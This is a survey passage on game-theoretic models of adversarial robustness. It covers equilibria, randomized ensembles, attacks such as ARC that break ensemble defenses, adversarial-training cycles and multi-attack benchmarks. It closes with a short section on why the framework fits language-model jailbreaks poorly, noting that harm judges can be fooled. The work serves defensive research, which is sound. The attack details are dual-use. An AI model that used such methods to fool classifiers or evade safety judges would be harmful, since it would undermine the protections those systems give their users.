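*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* proves that the game with two classes, the 0-1 loss and a defender who may use any classifier has a pure equilibrium. In a pure equilibrium, neither player randomizes.

The eight points on a line from the previous section illustrate the result. Class A has points at 1, 3, 9 and 20, class B has points at 2, 10, 14 and 30, and the attacker can move each point by up to 1. Consider this pair of strategies:

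- The defender answers "A" up to 12 and between 18 and 22, and "B" everywhere else.
- The attacker moves the points at 1 and 2 to 1.5, moves the points at 9 and 10 to 9.5, and leaves the rest alone.

The defender gets two of the eight points wrong, the B points that started at 2 and 10. No other classifier does better against this attack, because there is one point of each class at 1.5 and at 9.5. The attacker can't cause more errors against this classifier either, because the other six points stay on the correct side wherever the attacker moves them. The pair is therefore an equilibrium with a value of 25 percent, the same minimum that optimal transport gave.

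In general, the value of the game is the lowest error any classifier can reach after the attacker has made the two classes as hard to tell apart as the limit allows. The proof covers Euclidean space and other spaces with a midpoint property. Midpoints matter because the attacker makes two points indistinguishable by moving both to their midpoint, as in the example.

The attacker's strategy in this equilibrium does not depend on the classifier, so the attacker gains nothing by moving second. Randomizing doesn't help the defender either. Any mixture of classifiers gets at least two of the eight points wrong on average, because each classifier in it does.

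### Why a price on changes removes the equilibrium

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that the game has no equilibrium if neither player randomizes. This looks like the opposite conclusion, but their attacker incurs a penalty λ, between 0 and 1, for each input it alters, or a penalty proportional to the size of the change.

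In the example on the line, the equilibrium no longer holds once the attacker has to pay to move points. The defender's classifier already misclassifies the B points at 2 and 10, and the attacker can't cause any other errors. Moving a point would cost money and gain nothing, so the attacker leaves all eight in place. The defender's best response is then the classifier that labels all eight correctly. But the attacker can make that classifier mislabel five of them, so the attacker starts moving points again.

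The general proof follows the same pattern, starting with any classifier and the attacker's best response to it. The attacker can push inputs across the boundary from a strip on the "A" side. The attacker pushes every A input out of this strip but leaves the B inputs there alone, because the classifier already gets them wrong. The strip then contains only B inputs, so the defender would want to change the classifier's answer there from "A" to "B". The argument needs both classes to occur everywhere, so that the strip is sure to contain some B inputs.

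In the single-attack game, the attacker may submit anything in T(x) without such a penalty. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that an equilibrium can exist here. With two bell curves, for example, the attacker pushes both toward the boundary, and the best boundary stays where it was. They call this equilibrium trivial and consider it unrealistic for an attacker to have no reason to hold back.

They also infer that no deterministic classifier can withstand every attack, but the theorem does not prove this. A defender who moves first wants the classifier with the lowest worst-case error. Such a classifier can exist even if it is not the best response to any fixed attack.

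Their second theorem is that, when the attacker is penalized for changes, the defender can always improve on a single classifier by mixing in another. The second classifier is a best response to the best attack on the first, so it gives the opposite answer in the strip. In their illustrated example, the attacker can fool the original classifier on eight points, and adversarial training lowers this to seven. A coin toss between the original classifier and the second one leaves two points where the attacker always wins and nine where it wins half the time, for an average of 6.5.

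The guaranteed improvement can be very small. With a penalty of λ per altered input, the first classifier's weight α has to be larger than both λ and 1 − λ. By the calculation in the proof, the improvement is 1 − α times the share of inputs that belong to the other class and either lie in the strip or get moved into it. Since 1 − α is smaller than λ, the improvement is too. With a penalty of 0.05, it is less than 5 percentage points, and it goes to zero as the penalty does.

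### When both players randomize

Meunier and colleagues proved that the order of moves does not matter when both players may randomize. The defender draws a classifier from a probability distribution, and the attacker may move each input to a random point within distance ε. The loss must lie between zero and some fixed maximum and must not drop suddenly when an input reaches the decision boundary. The 0-1 loss for two classes meets these conditions if the classifier's score is continuous and a score of exactly zero counts as an error. Under these assumptions, the min-max and max-min errors are equal, so the duality gap is zero.

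Randomizing makes the payoff linear, because the expected loss of a mixture is the weighted average of its members' losses, whether the defender or the attacker randomizes. The attacker's set of reachable data distributions is also convex and compact, which means roughly that it contains all mixtures of its members and all their limits. A minimax theorem therefore guarantees that the game has the same value whichever player moves first. This argument fails for single neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two networks produces a third network with its own behavior, which is different from choosing between the two with equal probability.

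The attacker always has an optimal strategy, but the defender may only be able to get arbitrarily close to one, so in general the theorem guarantees only approximate equilibria. An exact equilibrium exists if, for instance, the defender chooses from a finite list of classifiers. If the attacker knows the defender's mixture, it gains nothing by randomizing. It needs to randomize only when it has to commit first, as in the example with versions L and R.

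A zero gap doesn't mean that mixing beats the best single classifier. Meunier and colleagues illustrate the benefit of mixing with "blue" inputs at 0 and equally many "red" inputs, half at −1 and half at 1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. They consider two classifiers, one that answers "red" only on the far left and one that does so only on the far right. Each has a robust error of 100 percent, and an even mixture of the two has 75 percent. But a classifier that always answers "blue" has a robust error of 50 percent, so the mixture is useful only to a defender who can't use that classifier. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* similarly finds that randomizing is unnecessary when the defender can use any classifier.

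Real defenders can't build every classifier, so mixtures of neural networks might still help in practice, but the theorem doesn't show how to find a good one. Meunier and colleagues give an algorithm that approaches the best mixture of a fixed list of classifiers by adjusting their probabilities. However, every step requires a nearly exact worst-case attack, which is usually NP-hard to compute.

### Mixtures of neural networks under a better attack

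Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture of two networks on CIFAR-10. They trained the first adversarially, generated adversarial examples against it, and trained the second on those examples in the ordinary way. The mixture used the first network 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent. Its accuracy was 55 percent against a version of PGD adapted to the mixture, with a limit of 8/255, compared with 42 percent for adversarial training alone. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83 to 80 percent.

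*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the adapted attack was flawed. The attack follows the gradient of the two networks' average loss. Suppose the attacker has an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, a horizontal shift of 0.4 fools classifier 1, and a vertical shift of 0.4 fools classifier 2. With equal weights, the average loss rises fastest along the diagonal, but a diagonal change of length 0.5 moves the input by only about 0.35 in each direction and fools neither classifier. The tester therefore measures zero error on this input. The true robust error is at least half, because a purely horizontal change would fool classifier 1, which is used half the time. As in the surrogate-loss objection to adversarial training, the attacker maximizes a convenient loss that does not track errors.

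Their own attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each, it tries to push the input just across that classifier's boundary, and it keeps the change only if the mixture's average accuracy doesn't rise. For linear classifiers that all get the original input right, they proved that ARC finds a change that fools at least one of them whenever such a change exists, though it may miss the most damaging change.

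They then used Pinot and colleagues' method to train mixtures for five network designs. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255.

| Network | Adversarial training alone, PGD | Mixture, adapted PGD | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
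| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |

Every mixture was much more accurate than its adversarially trained member under the old attack, but less accurate under ARC. Across the mixing probabilities tested, accuracy under ARC was highest with all the weight on the adversarially trained network, so the best policy was not to mix. Results were similar for street numbers, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Giving the old attack ten random restarts raised the ResNet-20 mixture's measured accuracy from 61.1 to 63.0 percent, because the attack optimizes the wrong objective and searching more thoroughly does not make it better at causing errors.

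Another of their tests closely resembles the two-classifier example. It used three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each withstood about 87 percent of the adversarial examples made against the others but none of those made against itself. If every permitted change fooled just one network, an even mixture of the three would be right about two thirds of the time. The mixture's measured accuracy was 43 percent under the old attack and 15 percent under ARC. Although examples made against one network rarely fooled the others, ARC found changes within the same limit that fooled several at once.

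Mixtures may still help. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for this and proposes a training method based on boosting, which builds an ensemble one classifier at a time. In tests that predate ARC, Meunier and colleagues trained up to four networks jointly against attacks on the whole mixture, which raised robust accuracy by a little over one point compared with a single network. Two networks took about four times as long to train as one, and four took about twelve times as long.

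### A one-step attack in equilibrium

Pal and Vidal found an equilibrium in a game where the classifier is fixed and both players only shift its inputs. The attacker and the defender each add a shift of ℓ2 length at most ε, and neither sees the other's choice first. The defender's shift can't depend on the input. Pal and Vidal assume two classes, full knowledge of the data distribution and a decision boundary that is straight within 2ε of every input. They also take the classifier's answer on the original input to be the correct label, so the clean error without a defense is zero by definition.

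Near a straight boundary, the most damaging direction for an attack is the shortest way across, whatever shift the defender adds. A single gradient step finds that direction, so the one-step attack is a best response to every defense. The defender's best response is a shift that keeps as many inputs as possible on the correct side after the attack. If several shifts tie for best, the defender may draw one at random, which Pal and Vidal call a form of randomized smoothing.

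The name is misleading because the defense adds no Gaussian noise and takes no vote over many noisy copies. As they point out, a single fixed shift also works, so the equilibrium doesn't need randomness. The defense may not protect much either. If all inputs lie within ε of one straight boundary, a shift of length ε away from it protects one class but not the other, so the robust error is 50 percent when the classes are equally common.

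They tested the defense on every pair of handwritten digits, scoring the networks as if their decision boundaries were locally straight. The defense raised average accuracy from 53 to 71 percent under the one-step attack and from 72 to 94 percent under PGD. The one-step attack was stronger in both cases because this scoring rule makes a single step optimal. On an ordinary network, the same result would suggest that PGD's search had failed.

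### Adversarial training that never settles

Even if a robust equilibrium exists, the players may not reach it by taking turns. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) treats adversarial training as a sequence of best responses, in which the defender fits a new model to each round of altered data.

The model has labels y of +1 and −1 and a linear classifier with one weight per feature. Given the label, the features are independent, and feature i has mean yμᵢ. The attacker can change each feature by at most ε (an ℓ∞ limit). The defender minimizes the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y × score), plus a penalty on large weights. Feature i is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its relation to the label.

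Take a non-robust feature with μ = 0.01 and a limit of ε = 0.02. For inputs labeled +1, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Current weight | Attacker's shift | Mean after the attack | Weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | Negative |
| 2 | Negative | +0.02 | +0.03 | Positive |
| 3 | Positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | Negative |

Each new model learns the reversed relation that the last attack created, and the next attack reverses it again. Balcan and colleagues proved that a non-robust feature's weight never keeps the same sign from one round to the next. If there are enough non-robust features and the penalty on weights is large enough, the weights on those features also don't shrink to zero, so training never converges.

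The equilibrium of the same game is robust. The attacker shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its mean, here 0.01 rather than the limit of 0.02, so that the feature carries no information about the label. The defender responds by giving the feature a weight of zero. The attacker then has no reason to change its shift, because a feature with zero weight doesn't affect the loss. Every equilibrium of the game has this classifier. An ordinary attack would not find the attacker's equilibrium shift, because nothing makes a search for the worst change stop at half the limit.

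A defender can reach the robust classifier by anticipating the attacker's response. For a linear classifier, an attacker can reduce the margin by at most ε × ‖w‖₁. Balcan and colleagues built this reduction into the training loss and minimized the result directly, so every adjustment of the weights accounted for the attacker's best response to the new weights. They proved that this gives every non-robust feature a weight of zero.

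One experiment compared the two methods on artificial data with one strong feature, which matched the label 70 percent of the time, and about 2,000 weak ones like the feature in the table. Alternating training reached 100 percent accuracy on unaltered data and 0 percent under attack. Direct minimization reached 70 percent on both. With both thresholds at 30 percent, only the defender using direct minimization wins. On handwritten 0s and 1s, with a limit of 64/255, robust accuracy after ten rounds was around 20 percent for alternating training and 80 percent for direct minimization.

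The result applies less clearly to adversarial training as researchers practice it. The theorem assumes that the defender fits each new model completely before the attacker responds, while the usual algorithm adjusts the parameters once and then attacks again. In the digit experiment, the two methods had similar robust accuracy when the defender took one gradient step per round. The accuracy of alternating training fell by 10 points with two steps and by almost 20 with three. Small updates between attacks seem to prevent much of the cycling, at least in this linear model.

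### What a defender gains by hiding its defense

The two-classifier example suggests that a defender should keep its choice of model secret. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measures how much secrecy helps when the attacker can't query the model and has to prepare adversarial examples on a substitute. The defender deploys either an ordinary or a defended model, and the attacker picks an ordinary or a defended substitute. The experiments covered nine attacks and a total of 181 models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

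Attackers usually did better when their substitute matched the defender's choice. For one attack, VNI-FGSM, the average errors on ImageNet were:

| Attacker's substitute | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces that its model is defended, the attacker uses a defended substitute and causes 36.41 percent error. If the defender keeps its choice secret, its best strategy is to deploy an ordinary model 21.5 percent of the time, which lowers the error by 0.34 points, to 36.07 percent, whichever substitute the attacker uses. Secrecy reduced error in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and data set, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, secrecy reduced error by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10.

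Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security, but their comparison doesn't allow a transparent defender to randomize. A defender could announce that it uses an ordinary model 21.5 percent of the time and still hold the error at 36.07 percent, as long as it doesn't reveal which model it has drawn. A white-box attacker can see the deployed model, so hiding the draw doesn't help in the single-attack game unless the model makes a new draw for each input.

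The attacker's choice of substitute had a much larger effect in their data. Earlier tests of transfer attacks had used only ordinary substitutes. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack with an ordinary substitute raised the error by 4.6 points, and the best with a defended substitute raised it by 17.2.

### From the value of the game to the thresholds

If the payoff is the error under attack, the value of the game is the lowest robust error that any permitted defense can guarantee. A defender can meet any robust threshold δ_r above this value, but no training method can meet one below it. For two classes, the transport formula gives the value for deterministic classifiers, and *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) calculates such limits for several real data sets. The value may be higher if the defender can build only some classifiers.

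The value can't test the clean threshold δ_c in this way, because the payoff doesn't include unaltered inputs. In the toy spam example, a filter that uses only feature 1 achieves the value of 5 percent. But if the thresholds are 4.5 percent for clean error and 20 percent for robust error, that filter loses, while one that uses feature 2 for one message in eight wins.

Clean error enters the game if the payoff is the overall error when a share ρ of inputs is under attack. Let V(ρ) be the value of that game. A defender can meet the thresholds δ_c on clean error and δ_r on robust error only if the limit they place on the overall error, (1 − ρ) × δ_c + ρ × δ_r, is at least V(ρ) for every ρ. If the defender may randomize, this condition is also sufficient, apart from borderline cases, because mixing two defenses averages their clean errors and gives a robust error no higher than the average of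 theirs.

For the toy filter, the test is strictest at the break-even attack share of 4/99, where V(ρ) is 5 percent. Thresholds of 4.5 and 10 percent fail because the weighted sum is only 4.7 percent. Raising the second threshold to 20 percent brings the sum to 5.1 percent, which passes.

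## Attacks outside the agreed set and after deployment

A defender who meets both thresholds has beaten an attacker who stays inside one agreed attack space. Real attackers can make changes outside that space, and the defender often can't predict which ones they will try.

### How far robustness carries over

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, measured what happens when the attacker goes beyond the space used in training. They adversarially trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, then let the attacker choose, for each image, between those changes and another kind. One added kind was spatial, which moves pixels slightly out of place instead of changing their color.

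| Changes available to the attacker | Accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy, with added penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.49% | 85.21% |
| ℓ2 up to 0.5 | 66.65% | 67.38% |
| The same, or color changes | 66.52% | 67.30% |
| The same, or ℓ2 up to 1 | 34.72% | 40.74% |
| The same, or ℓ∞ up to 12/255 | 6.44% | 13.43% |
| The same, or spatial changes | 0.76% | 34.40% |
| Any of these | 0.33% | 11.77% |

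Color changes barely reduce the network's accuracy, while spatial changes remove nearly all of it. People hardly notice when a picture shifts by one pixel, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images this is a large change by any ℓp distance, so training within a small ℓ2 ball never covers it. The ℓ∞ result has a similar cause, since moving every value by 12/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 size of about 2.6, five times the limit used in training.

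The 0.76 percent figure is for an attacker who may use either ℓ2 or spatial changes. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately on a larger network with the same ℓ2 training. The network scored 69.7 percent under ℓ2 changes and 2.08 percent under spatial changes.

The low scores show how little the original claim of 66.65 percent covers, but they don't refute it. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside a defense's stated limits is useful research but doesn't break the defense.

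The penalty in the last column discourages the network from giving very different outputs for two permitted versions of the same image. Although it uses only ℓ2 changes, it raised accuracy in the spatial test from 0.76 to 34.40 percent. A defender who gives up a few points of clean accuracy can evidently gain some robustness to unfamiliar changes.

### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) is a much broader comparison of 16 defended CIFAR-10 models. It uses nine types of change, including three ℓp distances, color changes and spatial changes, each at 20 strengths, for 180 attacks in total.

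Some attacks are harder to withstand than others, so they compared each model with a specialist, an 18-layer network that they had adversarially trained against the attack in question. The score is the model's accuracy as a percentage of the specialist's. If the specialist gets 60 percent of the attacked images right and the model gets 45 percent, the score is 75.

The best average score over all the attacks was 67.76, but the best score when each model was judged only on its own worst attack was 3.30. Dai and colleagues (2024) later cited this as 3.3 percent robustness, which slightly overstates it. The score is relative to a specialist's accuracy, which can't exceed 100 percent, so the model's accuracy under that attack was at most 3.3 percent, below the 10 percent expected from guessing at random among ten classes.

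None of the 16 models had trained on all the attacks, so the benchmark mostly measures how well their robustness transfers to attacks they hadn't trained on. Elastic distortions and spatial changes were generally the hardest to withstand. Some lessons from the single-attack case didn't hold. In one set of experiments, the smaller networks generally scored higher than the larger ones, and a million synthetic training images raised the average score but not the worst-case score.

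Accuracy is still low in newer results. In 2025, Dai and colleagues trained networks against one type of change and let the attacker pick the worst of 12 types for each image. Accuracy was 0.10 percent after ordinary ℓ2 training and 1.31 percent after ordinary ℓ∞ training. The best variant, which penalized output changes under random noise, reached 8.36 percent, but its clean accuracy fell from 85.5 to 78.0 percent. In April 2026, *Auto-ART*, a review of the robustness literature, ranked worst-case robustness to multiple attacks as the field's most important gap and named the 2023 benchmark as the closest work.

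### Whether real attackers face such limits

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had already questioned whether small changes to a given image describe any real security problem. They sorted attackers by what they may submit:

- **Indistinguishable change:** the attacker receives a random input and may alter it only in ways that a person cannot detect.
- **Content-preserving change:** the attacker receives a random input and may alter it visibly, as long as the content survives.
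- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker may submit anything that looks genuine to a person.
- **Content-constrained input:** the attacker may submit anything that carries a certain content, such as a program that still does its harmful work.
- **Unconstrained input:** the attacker may submit anything.

The usual ℓp game is closest to the first category, and they could not find a convincing product or service whose attackers face that constraint. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past an automated copyright check, but viewers will tolerate obvious cropping. Malware authors don't start from a random malicious program and change it slightly. Researchers often cite a subtly altered stop sign that fools self-driving cars, but a vandal could knock the sign over, and designers have to prepare for missing signs in any case.

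They also warned that a defense can win the small game and still make a system less secure. Many defenses raise the error rate on unmodified images, which helps an attacker who submits such images until the model misclassifies one. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this argument. He argued that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, so researchers should approximate the conditions a model will face.

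Their own experiment supports the concern about transfer. They took the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which was then the best defense against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, and altered only the background around each digit. People could still read the digits, but the classifier's accuracy fell to zero.

Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, conceded in 2019 that ℓp limits don't match real threats well. They defended the restricted problem as a necessary test because a model that fails it will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. As with hardness inversion, the reasoning is exact if the realistic attacker can make every change that the restricted one can. A model with 60 percent error under the ideal attack in the restricted game then has at least 60 percent error in the realistic one. The reasoning can fail when the realistic attacker can't make some of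 those changes. For example, someone who alters a physical sign can't set each pixel of the camera's image.

This reply justifies using the small game to reject defenses. It is a weaker reason to optimize for that game, because a low error there doesn't limit how high the realistic error can be.

### Several known attack spaces

Dai and colleagues (2024) extend the game by replacing the attack space T with a set K of k attack spaces. If both players know the whole set, the defender can aim for a low value of either of two errors:

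- average error: (1/k) × the sum over T in K of E[ℓ(M(P_T(x, y, M)), y)]
- worst-case error: E[max over T in K of ℓ(M(P_T(x, y, M)), y)]

Here P_T is the ideal attack within T. The worst-case version is still formally a single-attack game, because choosing the worst space for each input is the same as searching the union of all the spaces. The average version differs because it lets good performance against one attack compensate for failure against another. Dai and colleagues also consider an attacker who applies several kinds of change to the same image in sequence, which can produce images outside the union.

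Suppose spammers facing the toy filter learn to forge feature 1. They can flip feature 2 in space T₁ and feature 1 in space T₂, but they can't flip both features of one message.

| Filter | Error on T₁ | Error on T₂ | Average error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses feature 1 | 5% | 100% | 52.5% | 100% |
| Uses feature 2 | 100% | 1% | 50.5% | 100% |
| Always answers "spam" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

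A defender could hold the error to 5 percent against T₁ alone or 1 percent against T₂ alone, but no filter gets the worst-case error below 50 percent. Every spam message has a legitimate counterpart with the opposite features, and the attacker can make the two identical by flipping one feature in each.

Whether a useless filter can win depends on the winning rule. In the 2023 game, Dai and colleagues let the defender win if its error is at most γ times the lowest error that any available model could achieve. The filter that always answers "spam" has the lowest possible worst-case error, so it wins with γ = 1, although fixed error thresholds would reject it.

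For image classifiers, the kinds of change don't conflict this completely. *S2O* (2026), which trains networks against three ℓp distances at once, notes that accuracy against an attacker who can choose among several types of change can't exceed the lowest accuracy against any one type. It can come close, though. One of the 2025 networks had 37.8 percent accuracy under ℓ∞ changes, its weakest type, and 36.0 percent when the attacker could choose among four types.

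Training on one kind of change can reduce robustness to another. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, started with a network trained against ℓ∞ changes and briefly retrained it against other types, one after another. The total losses in robust accuracy were larger than the gains. Training against ℓp changes improved robustness to most of the other types, such as blur and fog, but training against most of those tended to reduce ℓp robustness. They propose picking one of 21 types at each training step, favoring those that have recently improved overall robustness.

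### Attack spaces the defender does not know

The game changes more fundamentally when the attacker has options that the defender doesn't know about, because the original defender chooses A with full knowledge of T. In their 2022 definition, Dai and colleagues call an attacker unforeseen if its true space T strictly contains the space S used in training. Let L_T and L_S be a model's expected losses under the two ideal attacks, and let L̂_S be its loss under attack on the training sample. Then

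L_T − L̂_S = (L_T − L_S) + (L_S − L̂_S)

The first bracket is the loss from preparing for the wrong attack space, and more data from S doesn't necessarily reduce it. The second is the ordinary gap between a sample and the full distribution.

They bounded the first bracket using a quantity called variation, which is the largest difference between the network's outputs on any two permitted versions of an input, averaged over the data. If the loss changes by at most ρ per unit change in output, then L_T − L_S is at most ρ times the variation over T, so the loss can't increase much if the outputs barely change.

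The defender can't measure variation over an unknown T, so the penalty reduces variation over S instead. That helps only if low variation over S implies low variation over T. A proof of such a link exists for certain linear models and ℓp limits, but it doesn't cover neural networks, and its bounds can be loose. No link exists in general if S contains only the original input, because variation over S is then zero for every network.

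### Knowledge that grows over time

In the original game, a successful new attack simply means that the defender has lost. Dai and colleagues (2024) argue that a deployed system also needs resilience, the ability to recover quickly. They let the attacker's set of known spaces grow over time and set four requirements for when a new space appears:

- Error on the previously known spaces stays at or below δ_k.
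- Error on the enlarged set is at most δ_u, a looser threshold.
- Within a recovery time Δt, error on the enlarged set falls to δ_k or below.
- Clean error never exceeds δ_c.

The defender in this setting learns only from altered inputs that arrive after deployment. These inputs come without correct labels or their unaltered originals, and an attacker can submit misleading ones to corrupt the defender's update.

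Their simpler continual game avoids these difficulties by letting the defender learn the definition of a new attack space, for instance from a published paper or the company's own security team. Each player has a set of known spaces that can grow, and the defender can deploy a new model at any time. The clean threshold δ_c always applies. The robust threshold depends on the situation:

| Situation at time t | Robust error must be at most |
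|---|---|
| The attacker knows a space that the defender doesn't | δ_u |
| The defender learned of a new space less than Δt ago | δ_u |
| Neither | δ_k |

Δt is measured from when the defender learns of the attack, not from when the attacker begins using it. A defender who never discovers an attack can therefore stay at δ_u indefinitely and still win, which the definition of resilience doesn't allow.

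The single-attack game is the special case in which both players always know the same single space T. Only the last row applies, because the attacker never knows more than the defender and no new space appears. With one space, the average and worst-case errors both equal the ordinary robust error. If δ_k = δ_r and the defender keeps one model throughout, the winning rule is the original one. The game becomes the known multi-attack game if the shared set is fixed but contains several spaces, and the unforeseen multi-attack game if the sets are fixed but the attacker's contains extra spaces.

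In 2025, Dai and colleagues tested the first defense designed for the continual game. They first trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ2 attacks, then updated it as spatial, ℓ∞ and color attacks were introduced in turn. The table gives accuracy after each update when the attacker may choose among all the types known so far.

| Latest type learned | Retrain on latest type only | Retrain on worst known type for each image | Sample known types, with penalty |
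|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 (initial training) | 69.70% | 69.70% | 69.84% |
| Spatial | 41.05% | 51.32% | 55.83% |
| ℓ∞ | 7.95% | 35.18% | 35.68% |
| Color | 2.49% | 36.02% | 34.92% |

Retraining only on the latest type made the network less accurate on earlier ones. Its accuracy under spatial changes fell from 54.5 to 11.2 percent after retraining on ℓ∞ changes. The method in the last column keeps sampling older types and penalizes the distance between the outputs for an image and its altered version. Each update took about three hours. Training a new network from scratch on the worst of all four types took 61 hours and gave 37.44 percent accuracy. Training from scratch gave better results on the other two data sets tested.

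On these measurements, the method in the last column would win with δ_c at 14 percent, δ_k at 66 percent and Δt at four hours only if δ_u were about 85 percent. The network in use when ℓ∞ changes first appeared classified only 15.4 percent of those images correctly. That is little better than random guessing, so a defender who needs useful protection before the update would lose.

### Why the game loses precision for language models

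The continual game still assumes that someone can eventually write down each attack space and recognize an error. Rando and colleagues argue that neither is generally possible for language models, which produce free text instead of choosing from a list of labels.

An attacker of an image classifier has to stay near the original image, because changing the image enough can change the right answer. A harmful answer, such as working instructions for a weapon, is wrong whatever the user typed, so there is no natural reason to keep the attacker near a starting text, and researchers almost always allow any input. Some also let the attacker retrain the model, which the single-attack game forbids.

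If T(x) contains every possible text, the starting input x no longer matters. For a given forbidden answer, either some text produces it or none does, so a deterministic model's robust error under the ideal attack is 100 percent or zero. A threshold such as 10 percent is then meaningful only as an average over a list of forbidden answers that someone has to choose.

The loss function is also hard to define. Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but these judges make mistakes and can be fooled. A defense that filters answers much as the judge does may score almost perfectly and still let through the attacks that the judge misses. The clean error is unclear too, because a chatbot has no single task. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, like a classifier that always gives the same answer. No agreed test measures how much less useful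 a defense makes a model.

The difficulty is less severe when a language model acts as a software agent, because an error can then be concrete, such as sending an email the user didn't authorize. A program can check for that error, although the set of texts that might cause it remains unlimited.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real security. They accept that demonstrations on loosely defined problems are valuable when the potential harm is clear. For scientific progress, however, they recommend well-defined subproblems, for example ones that limit the attacker to a fixed-length prefix or to bounded changes in a sentence. These limits would restore a definite T(x), but the players would still need an exact rule for which answers count as errors.
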